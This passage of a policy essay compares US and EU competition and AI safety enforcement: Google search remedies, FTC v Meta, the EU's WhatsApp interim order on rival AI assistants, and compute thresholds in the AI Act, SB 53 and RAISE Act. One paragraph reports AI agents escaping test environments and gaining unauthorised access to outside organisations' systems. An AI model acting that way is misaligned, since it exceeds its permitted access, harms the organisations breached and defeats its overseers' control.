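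The trial ended in November 2023. According to Mehta's remedies decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), no trial witness testified that generative AI threatened search engines in the near term. When the remedies hearing opened in April 2025, the first witness described AI as an emerging competitor. Google estimated that ChatGPT was by then receiving 1.2 billion queries a day. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years.

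Google argued that the remedy should not cover AI products in general, because they were not part of the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta relied on a 2002 ruling in the Microsoft case that had extended the remedy to server software because it could threaten Windows much as browsers once had. Chatbots can answer a broad range of questions, so they could likewise threaten Google's search engine, even though people also use them to write code or make images. Google had already conceded that the court could restrict how it distributes its own AI products.

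The limits on exclusive deals therefore cover the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as Google Search and Chrome. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini to get the Play Store, or tie payments for one of these products to the placement of another. It also may not stop a partner from distributing a rival search engine, browser or AI product, or make payments depend on a partner keeping one of these products in place for more than a year.

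Google had already begun to sign contracts of this kind for AI. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2025, Google pays Samsung for phones on which Gemini opens when the owner holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". The agreement runs for three years, with a chance to leave each year, and lets Samsung carry rival assistants. Some of Google's other contracts restricted rival assistants or were unclear about them. Google waived those terms for Motorola, AT&T and Verizon on 17 April 2025, five days before the hearing, so the case changed Google's conduct before Mehta ruled on the remedy.

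### The data Google must share

A search engine needs an index, a database of web pages it can choose results from. Witnesses said a company can fairly quickly build an index good enough for 80% of queries, but the unusual queries in the remaining 20% are much harder to answer. Chatbots have the same problem when they search the web to check or update their answers. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership that would have helped ChatGPT do this, and Google declined.

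Google must now give each "qualified competitor" one copy of basic information about the pages in Google's index, including their addresses, when Google first found and last visited them, and how likely they are to be spam. Google may charge only the cost of supplying it. The copy leaves out the pages' content, which competitors must collect themselves. Google must also share data on what people searched for and how they used the results, at least twice for each competitor and up to a cap that Mehta had not yet set. It must also supply rivals with search results and search advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology.

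Mehta changed two definitions so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. The plaintiffs' draft covered firms with a plan to compete "in" search or search advertising. A chatbot developer might not meet that description, so he changed "in" to "in or with" and added AI products to the definition of a competitor. Recipients must also meet data security standards and pose no risk to national security. The EU's decision on search data requires an established company to have offered search for two years, but Mehta's definition does not.

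The judge refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its Gemini models. The plaintiffs had not shown that Google's advantage in search had given it a better chatbot, and Gemini had no clear lead over its rivals in factual accuracy.

### Chrome, payments and the case for restraint

The plaintiffs also wanted Google to sell Chrome. Mehta refused, for reasons that would apply equally well if chatbots didn't exist. MLex attributed his refusal mainly to AI, citing his remark that it had "changed the course of this case", but he made that remark in the introduction to his opinion.

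The illegal contracts covered defaults on other companies' products, and Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose them. American courts require stronger evidence of causation for a break-up than for limits on conduct, and Google also owed much of its success to the quality of its search engine. The case concerned only the US market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States. Mehta also doubted that Chrome would work as well without Google's infrastructure.

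Other American judges have been similarly cautious. A judge in Virginia let Google keep its advertising technology business. Federal authorities have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

AI mattered more to the decision on payments. The plaintiffs asked for a ban on nearly all of Google's payments for search distribution. Mehta accepted that a ban might open the market, but he worried about the companies that depend on the money. Mozilla, for example, said it might have to close Firefox. Even without payments, many partners would probably keep Google as the default, so Google would get the same traffic for free.

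Mehta then added that letting the payments continue was "more palatable" than it had been at the end of the first trial. AI companies were now raising huge sums, which gave him hope that Google would not outbid a better product. He also wrote that the court should be cautious because it had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was not a judge's strength.

His hope seems optimistic. OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion, which would cover Google's 2021 payments for about a year and a half if OpenAI spent it on nothing else. A rival does not need every default, but Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion from Google in 2022. Elsewhere in the opinion, Mehta found that AI had not yet fundamentally changed competition in search. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without winning any new defaults, while American queries on Google had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews.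 These findings concern the present, so they don't contradict his hope, but they suggest that Google's payments will remain hard to match for some time.

Mehta also refused to ban Google from favouring its own AI products on Android and Chrome, because he had never found such favouritism illegal. He noted that Meta, Microsoft and xAI promote their chatbots through their own services too. He likewise rejected a proposal to give publishers more control over Google's use of their content, because it had nothing to do with the illegal contracts.

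European authorities have since acted on both subjects without having to prove a violation. The Commission ordered Google to open Android functions to rival assistants, and the CMA created a duty to protect publishers. An American court must fit the remedy to the violation, so it can extend the remedy to a new product more easily than to a new kind of conduct.

### The appeal and the disputes over compliance

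The parties then disagreed about the wording of the final judgment. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) addresses that wording in 95 pages and is dated 5 December, three months after the remedies decision.

Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopolisation but reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its gains from illegal conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google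 jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the trial court the enforcers' demands go beyond the remedies order. If Google wins its appeal, the duty to share data will probably disappear with the verdict. If the enforcers win, Mehta may have to reconsider the payments, using newer evidence about how well AI companies can compete for defaults.

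### Which date's market counts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It said Meta had protected this monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The market it proposed contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

Judge James Boasberg let the FTC's case against Meta proceed in 2022 but warned that the agency might face "a tall task" in proving it, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. In 2024 he sent most of the case to trial. The trial lasted six weeks in the spring of 2025, and he ruled for Meta on 18 November.

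The FTC had sued under a law that allows injunctions against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules the agency enforces. Boasberg concluded that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC lost because it didn't prove this, regardless of how much power Meta had when it bought the two apps.

The relevant date depends partly on what an authority seeks. A fine punishes past conduct, so the European Commission could fine Intel for payments that had ended before its decision. An injunction changes what a company does in the future, and there is less reason for one if the company has lost its market power. In the Google case the date made little difference, because Google was still dominant in 2025 and no rival had taken market share from it.

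Acquisitions are harder to fit into this scheme. If Instagram would have become a strong independent rival, Meta still benefits from having bought it, even though TikTok has since arrived. Under Boasberg's approach, that continuing benefit is not enough unless Meta is still a monopolist.

### How TikTok and YouTube changed the market

Judge Boasberg began his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the FTC's case against Meta with Heraclitus's remark that nobody steps into the same river twice. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes him as saying that social networking apps "may have been a market unto themselves" when the FTC sued, but no longer were. Feeds that had once been full of friends' posts now consisted largely of short videos recommended by AI. In its appeal brief, Meta puts friends' posts at less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to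 MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

The usual price-rise test for defining a market is hard to apply to free apps, so Boasberg relied on evidence of how people spend their time. The law firm Kellogg Hansen (2025), which represented Meta, says this evidence included field experiments, app outages, India's ban on TikTok and data on app use. If people spend more time on Instagram when TikTok is unavailable, they probably regard the two as substitutes. The evidence showed large shifts in time among Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

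But an outage is a much bigger change than a small price rise. Somebody who watches YouTube while Facebook is down might still go back to Facebook for a cousin's photos and put up with more ads to see them. Boasberg's partial answer was that people now mostly share things with friends on Meta's apps in the same way they share videos from TikTok and YouTube. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that he also found the four platforms' features nearly identical. Once he included TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta did not have monopoly power.

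The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate its case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have filed briefs supporting Meta, which address social media competition and the law that allows the FTC to sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The appeals court may therefore have to decide which date to use when it assesses the market.

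### Did the delay help or hurt?

Defenders of case-by-case enforcement can argue that the courts adapted to facts a fixed list of duties would have missed, and the Google case gives this argument some support. OpenAI released ChatGPT 25 months after the complaint, so a judge who ordered a remedy within two years of the complaint would have had little reason to think about chatbots. Mehta could consider them because he held a separate remedies hearing, which added about a year to the case.

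But a list can adapt too, as the Commission showed in July 2026 when it applied the DMA's search-data duty to chatbots. Judge Mehta had reached a similar result ten months earlier in the Justice Department's case against Google. The department had sued only two months before the Commission proposed the DMA, so the lawsuit was slightly faster on chatbots' access to search data, at least up to the date of the decision.

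The updated remedy may help OpenAI, but it came too late for companies that failed while the lawsuit was pending. One of them, Neeva, a search engine built on AI, closed in 2023 because it could not get enough distribution.

Critics instead conclude that slow cases let companies escape sanctions or face weaker ones. In the Google case, they are partly right about payments, where the growth of AI made Mehta more willing to hold back, but mostly wrong about Chrome. Even on payments, he would have been just as concerned about Mozilla and the phone makers in an earlier ruling.

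The criticism fits the Meta case better, but not perfectly. Boasberg wrote only that a separate market "may" have existed in 2020, so nobody knows whether the FTC would have won an earlier trial. The agency also caused much of the delay. It let both purchases go ahead and sued about eight years after Meta bought Instagram, and the court then took five years to decide the case.

If Meta did have a monopoly in those years, any harm to users and advertisers has gone without a remedy in this case. Breaking up the company now might still be a mistake, because it would disrupt popular products when a breakup is no longer needed to restore competition. The bigger problem is weaker deterrence, because a company that wants to buy a promising rival can reasonably hope that the market will have changed by the time anybody challenges the purchase in court.

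Judging the market at the end of the case also gives the defendant some influence over what the court finds. Meta's apps came to resemble TikTok partly because Meta redesigned them to show more recommended videos. Meta had an obvious commercial reason for the redesign, and copying a successful rival is normal competition. But the redesign also weakened the FTC's claim that Meta's apps were different from TikTok.

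### How a remedy can stay current

One way to keep a remedy from going out of date is to define products by what they do. Google proposed to protect only rival chatbots that were stand-alone mobile apps. Judge Mehta used a broader definition of AI products for Google's agreements with browser developers, and he told the parties to allow for AI products that Google might launch later.

An American injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, which limits how general it can be. Mehta rejected as too vague a ban on any conduct with the purpose or effect of evading the judgment. The DMA contains a similar ban, so Google has more room to evade its duties in new ways in the United States than in the EU.

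The one-year limit on default contracts may be the most useful provision for a fast-changing market, because nobody has to predict the next product. Suppose Google pays a phone maker to make Gemini its default assistant from January 2027, and a start-up releases a better assistant that March. The start-up would wait 34 months to compete for the default under a three-year contract, but only ten months under Mehta's order. The start-up would still have to offer the phone maker enough to give up Google's payments.

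The copy of Google's index will age faster. Mehta chose a single copy because he wanted to help rivals get started without letting them depend on Google's work. That is reasonable for established websites, which a rival can keep visiting on its own, but less helpful for pages that appear later. He allowed repeated releases of data on users' searches because ranking systems need fresh examples.

A technical committee of five experts will help the enforcers carry out the judgment. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee will advise on which companies qualify, how to protect users' privacy and how often Google must release search data. The plaintiffs also wanted the committee to have the power to add new kinds of ranking data to the list of what Google must share, but Mehta refused because Google was entitled to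 know exactly what that list included. The committee can therefore update the details of the remedy but cannot widen it.

Reporting duties could give enforcers early warning of a change in the market. The plaintiffs asked for 30 days' notice before Google invested in AI companies or formed partnerships with them, including deals too small to report under the ordinary merger rules. Mehta refused because the case had not involved any illegal acquisition. He did require Google to disclose important changes to its advertising auctions. This should help advertisers notice hidden price increases, but enforcers would learn little about AI from these disclosures.

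The judgment lasts six years. Google wanted three, and the plaintiffs proposed up to ten. An expiry date limits the damage from an order that has become useless, because it expires without anyone having to persuade a court to end it. But six years is a long time in AI, and the order may need changes well before it expires.

Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider banning payments, or imposing a milder measure, if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition. There is precedent for this in a 1968 case, in which the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation because competition had not returned ten years after the original judgment.

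However, Mehta did not set a date for the review or explain how he would measure competition. The plaintiffs had made a more definite proposal for Android, under which Google might have had to sell it if competition had not increased substantially within five years. Mehta rejected this partly because they had no evidence that a sale was feasible. A clause could avoid that problem by setting only the date of a review and the figures to examine, such as the share of new phones with a rival's search engine or assistant as the default. The court would then choose the remedy at the review.

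## Emergency orders in the case of WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

To keep a market from changing while it builds a case, an authority can sometimes order interim measures, which make a firm stop or reverse a practice until the investigation ends. In June 2026 the European Commission used this power against Meta, which had shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The order came less than eight months after Meta announced the ban.

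### The legal test and why the Commission rarely uses it

Regulation 1/2003, the EU's law on antitrust procedure, sets two main conditions for emergency orders. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight", which requires less proof than a final decision. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, meaning harm that a final decision could not undo. A financial loss to one company is not enough. The order must also be proportionate, as Kirkwood explains in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (2026).

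In 1980 the EU's courts recognised the Commission's power to issue emergency orders, but the Commission has used it only twice since the regulation took effect in 2004, first against the chipmaker Broadcom and then against Meta. News reports gave different dates for the Broadcom order. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) described the Meta order as the first since 2019, while the Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* called it the first in 17 years. The second figure probably comes from the Commission's press release, which wrongly dates the Broadcom decision to 2009. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, gave the correct year, 2019, in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), as did Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

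The Commission has had reasons to hesitate before ordering interim measures. In 2001 it ordered them against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, but an EU court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

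The procedure is also slow for an emergency. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* explains that the Commission follows largely the same steps as in a full case, including access to the file, written replies and an oral hearing. National authorities often have simpler procedures and a lower threshold. In February 2026, the law firm expected the Commission to propose a shorter procedure later that year but to leave the legal test mostly unchanged.

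### How Meta closed WhatsApp to its rivals

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface, the WhatsApp Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to answer passengers' questions. AI developers used it to let people text an assistant like any other contact, without installing another app. The Spanish company Factoria Elcano launched its assistant, Luzia, on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023, and OpenAI brought ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024.

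Meta had invited developers to build AI services for WhatsApp, according to a Meta document cited in the Italian Competition Authority's (2025) decision on the case. Developers originally paid Meta for their assistants' conversations with users. Elcano told the authority that it paid Meta about $5,000 a month at first and more than $1 million a little over a year later. In November 2024, Meta made these conversations free for all businesses, including developers of AI assistants.

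Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025 and gave it a prominent button and a place in the search bar. That July, the Italian authority began investigating whether this abused Meta's dominance. On 15 October, Meta changed its terms to ban AI companies from using WhatsApp's business interface if AI was the main service they offered. Other businesses could still use AI there, for example to take restaurant orders. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026.

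The Italian authority opened an interim procedure on 25 November and on 22 December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The authority needed only 27 days, partly because it had been investigating Meta AI for months and had questioned OpenAI and the French AI developer Mistral in October. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta let rival assistants stay on WhatsApp in Italy but introduced a fee for them.

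### From a ban to a fee

The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) except Italy. It issued a first set of charges on 9 February 2026. By then the ban was in force outside Italy, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they would remove their assistants from WhatsApp.

Meta replied to the charges on 2 March. Two days later it readmitted rivals for a fee, much as it had done in Italy. The Commission then had to assess the new policy. On 15 April it issued further charges that treated the fee as having the same effect as the ban, as described in its *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. It also extended its investigation to Italy. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, as Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

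On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. Access was free under those terms, so Meta could not comply by charging a different fee. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera hopes to finish before then, but the investigation could take longer. Kirkwood cites a study that found such investigations last almost four years on average, which would mean a decision in late 2029. The regulation allows the Commission to renew interim measures if necessary.

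### The reasoning on access, fees and harm

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) finds that, at first sight, Meta has dominated the market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. The Italian decision gives some of the evidence for a similar finding. More than 60% of people in the EU use WhatsApp, and Meta's share of the market is above 60%. The app also has strong network effects.

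The Commission described the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. This closely follows the Android Auto judgment, which held that refusing access to such a platform can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants can do without WhatsApp. That seems doubtful after the judgment, unless Meta can show that it built the interface only for customer service. Meta's earlier invitations to AI developers will make this hard to show.

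Meta also says assistants don't need WhatsApp, because people can find them through app stores, websites and devices, according to Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot before it was available on WhatsApp. But OpenAI wrote in an internal document from June 2025, quoted in the Italian decision, that one purpose of its WhatsApp service was to "counter Meta's distribution advantage". OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

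Smaller developers depend more on WhatsApp. The Interaction Company of California built its assistant, Poke, to work only inside messaging apps, and relied mainly on WhatsApp in Europe. According to Meta's own figures, more than half of Europeans' requests to Meta AI come through WhatsApp, which also suggests that the app is a valuable route to users.

The Commission has explained less about the fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Ribera called it "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no further details. One likely problem is that an assistant exchanges far more messages with each person than an ordinary business does. If Meta charged 5 cents for each message a business sends, to use invented figures, an airline that sent a passenger three messages about a flight would pay 15 cents. An assistant that answered 20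 questions a day from one user would pay €30 a month for that user, which is more than many people would pay for the assistant.

Irreparable harm is the most uncertain part of the case. The Commission argues that small companies can still challenge large ones in AI assistants, so losing a major route to users now could decide the competition before the investigation ends. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) added that consumers rarely change their habits. In its later decision, it also cited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had told investors he doubted that people would use several assistants for the same kind of activity.

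If Zuckerberg is right, a few months of exclusive access could be worth a lot to Meta. But nobody has shown how many people would stay with Meta AI once its rivals returned, and switching to another chatbot is easy. The risk is more convincing for a company like Interaction than for OpenAI, because Interaction might run out of money during a long investigation.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored meaningful access.

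### Why the Digital Markets Act did not help

WhatsApp has been a designated service under the DMA since September 2023, so Meta already had duties under the law when it changed its terms. Article 7 requires Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp, but it doesn't require Meta to give AI assistants access to the business interface.

Other duties don't cover the conduct either. Article 6(7), which the Commission used to open Android, applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants. Article 6(12) requires fair and non-discriminatory terms of access for businesses, almost exactly what the AI developers wanted, but lawmakers applied it only to app stores, search engines and social networks, not to messaging. The general duties on personal data and portability apply to WhatsApp, but they wouldn't have stopped Meta from excluding an assistant.

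Steptoe better explains why the Commission chose competition law over the DMA. The Commission can order interim measures under Article 24 of the DMA only if a gatekeeper appears to have broken one of the DMA's duties, and none of them fitted the conduct. Hausfeld suggests that the Commission may have chosen competition law because the conduct was serious and the case was urgent, but urgency alone can't explain the choice, because the DMA also allows interim measures.

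Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* describes the DMA's "static rulebook" as poorly suited to concerns like those in the WhatsApp case. The Commission could try to extend Article 6(12) to messaging by delegated act, but that could take 22 months. Article 102 is not limited to a list of services and already covered the conduct.

### The order and the Google decisions

A month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission adopted its specification decision on rival assistants' access to Android. The two procedures took about the same time, but their compliance deadlines were very different.

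| | WhatsApp, Italy | WhatsApp, Commission | Android, Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure opened | 25 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Decision | 22 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Days to decision | 27 | 187 | 170 |
| Time to comply | Immediate | 5 working days | Up to 12.5 months for most measures |

The Commission might have reached its WhatsApp order sooner than the Android decision if Meta had not switched to fees. The second set of charges came 65 days after the first, and Meta had a right to reply to both.

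The compliance times differ mostly because the companies had different work to do. Meta only had to reopen an interface that rivals had used until January, and Ribera emphasised that the Commission was not asking for new engineering. Google has to build safe ways for rival assistants to use functions it had reserved for its own services. An interim order would probably not have given rivals that access in five days.

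Interim measures are most useful when a company withdraws access that rivals already had. They are less suited to a product that was closed from the start, because there are no earlier terms to restore and an authority would have to design new ones before finishing its investigation. A specification decision takes effect more slowly but settles what the gatekeeper owes its rivals, whereas the WhatsApp order leaves open whether Meta broke the law.

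Meta also either banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp or charged them a fee for five months in most of Europe. A suitable duty under the DMA would have made the ban unlawful from the first day.

### Objections to the order

Meta's main complaint is that the Commission has let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The complaint has some merit, because assistants used to pay for their conversations, and the free terms the Commission restored were less than a year old when Meta introduced the ban. OpenAI had offered to contribute to infrastructure costs, and Poke's developer told MLex that it would accept reasonable charges, preferably per user rather than per message.

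The Commission could have let Meta charge a modest fee, or required free access only for small companies. Either option would have addressed much of Meta's complaint. But setting a fair fee would have required evidence about Meta's costs, and the companies would probably have argued over it for months. The Commission could restore the old price immediately, and Meta had chosen that price itself. Limiting free access to small companies would have excluded OpenAI, weakening the assistant best able to compete with Meta AI.

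Another objection is that the Commission imposed a remedy before it had proved an abuse. If it later finds that Meta acted lawfully, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages for up to three years without payment, and those rivals may have used the time to win customers from it. If the Commission had waited and then found an abuse, some developers might already have closed. Meta can easily bear the losses from a mistaken order, but a final decision could not restore a start-up that had failed. This favours an order as long as the case against Meta is reasonably strong.

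The order may also make companies more cautious about opening their platforms. Steptoe explains that an authority can more easily challenge the withdrawal of access than a refusal to grant it. A company unsure whether it wants AI assistants on its service might now keep them out or charge them from the start. Clear advance notice that access is temporary might reduce this risk, but the case doesn't establish how much notice would be enough.

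Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order. The court's view of irreparable harm will matter for later AI cases, because Ribera has said the Commission will use interim measures again in similar circumstances. If the court accepts that a young market might tip within a few years, the next order will be easier to defend. A ruling like the one on IMS Health would probably discourage the Commission from trying again for some time.

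### Which assistants have returned

Two days after the order, Interaction said that Poke would return to WhatsApp in Europe, as Ferrari and Crofts reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (2026). The company was "very happy" with the decision, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

There is less public evidence about the other assistants. Steptoe wrote after the five-day deadline that nobody had yet publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. According to MLex, Meta had paused the rollout of its new policy before the order, so some developers may have been able to return earlier. Larger companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft also have to decide whether rebuilding a service on WhatsApp is worth the trouble, since they can reach most of their users in other ways.

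The Commission's order leaves Meta AI with an advantage over its rivals. Rivals can use the business interface, but people still have to find them and add them as contacts, while Meta AI has a button in the app. The Italian investigation initially focused on this advantage.

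## Designation and lawsuits in AI safety

Governments also choose between advance designation and case-by-case enforcement when AI products endanger people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and newer laws in California and New York place duties on the most powerful models, or on their developers, before anybody proves harm. Families in the United States have instead sued chatbot companies after a death, and Italy's privacy authority used a general law to force changes to ChatGPT. Delay matters even more here than in competition policy, because a late judgment cannot help someone who has died, whereas an assistant that Meta shut out of WhatsApp could return five months later.

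### How the AI Act identifies the riskiest models

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk". The dangers include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

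Under the main test, set out in Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion tokens would be just above it, though its capabilities would probably be almost the same.

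The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The reasoning behind this deadline, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers reserve computing power well before a large training run and so can tell in advance that they will cross the threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The criteria include test results and reach, and the Commission presumes high reach if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

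Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess such a designation. By then, the provider may well have replaced the model.

This process is much faster than designation under the DMA, which uses a three-year test. The difference makes sense because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

Once a model is in the group, its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. These duties work more like standards than the threshold does, since somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. A code of practice supplies some of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among its signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

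### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, which is generous given how quickly they replace their models.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. They left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. The European Commission explains that they postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Starting on 2 December 2026, the amended law also bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent. The EU can therefore amend a technology law faster than it passed the DMA, but much of this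 amendment delayed duties the EU had already adopted.

The first test of enforcement concerned models that broke into other organisations' systems. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

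The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office's enforcement unit had 36 people, according to The Next Web. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order, and that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

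By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to a Euronews report. The office moved beyond informal talks faster than the Commission had over Google's search data, but its requests do not require the companies to change their products.

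Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, partly because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent that escapes. If a court read the exemption broadly, a provider would have to report an unreleased model's size, but the act would not cover some of the model's most dangerous behaviour.

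### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue, including affiliates, also exceeds $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

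New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It originally combined the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it also gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, so the state may be able to update details without another statute.

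| Law | Test for the strictest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
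| EU Digital Services Act | Platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models when Hochul signed the amendments, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Companies now face some risk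 of preparing for state duties that later no longer apply.

### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

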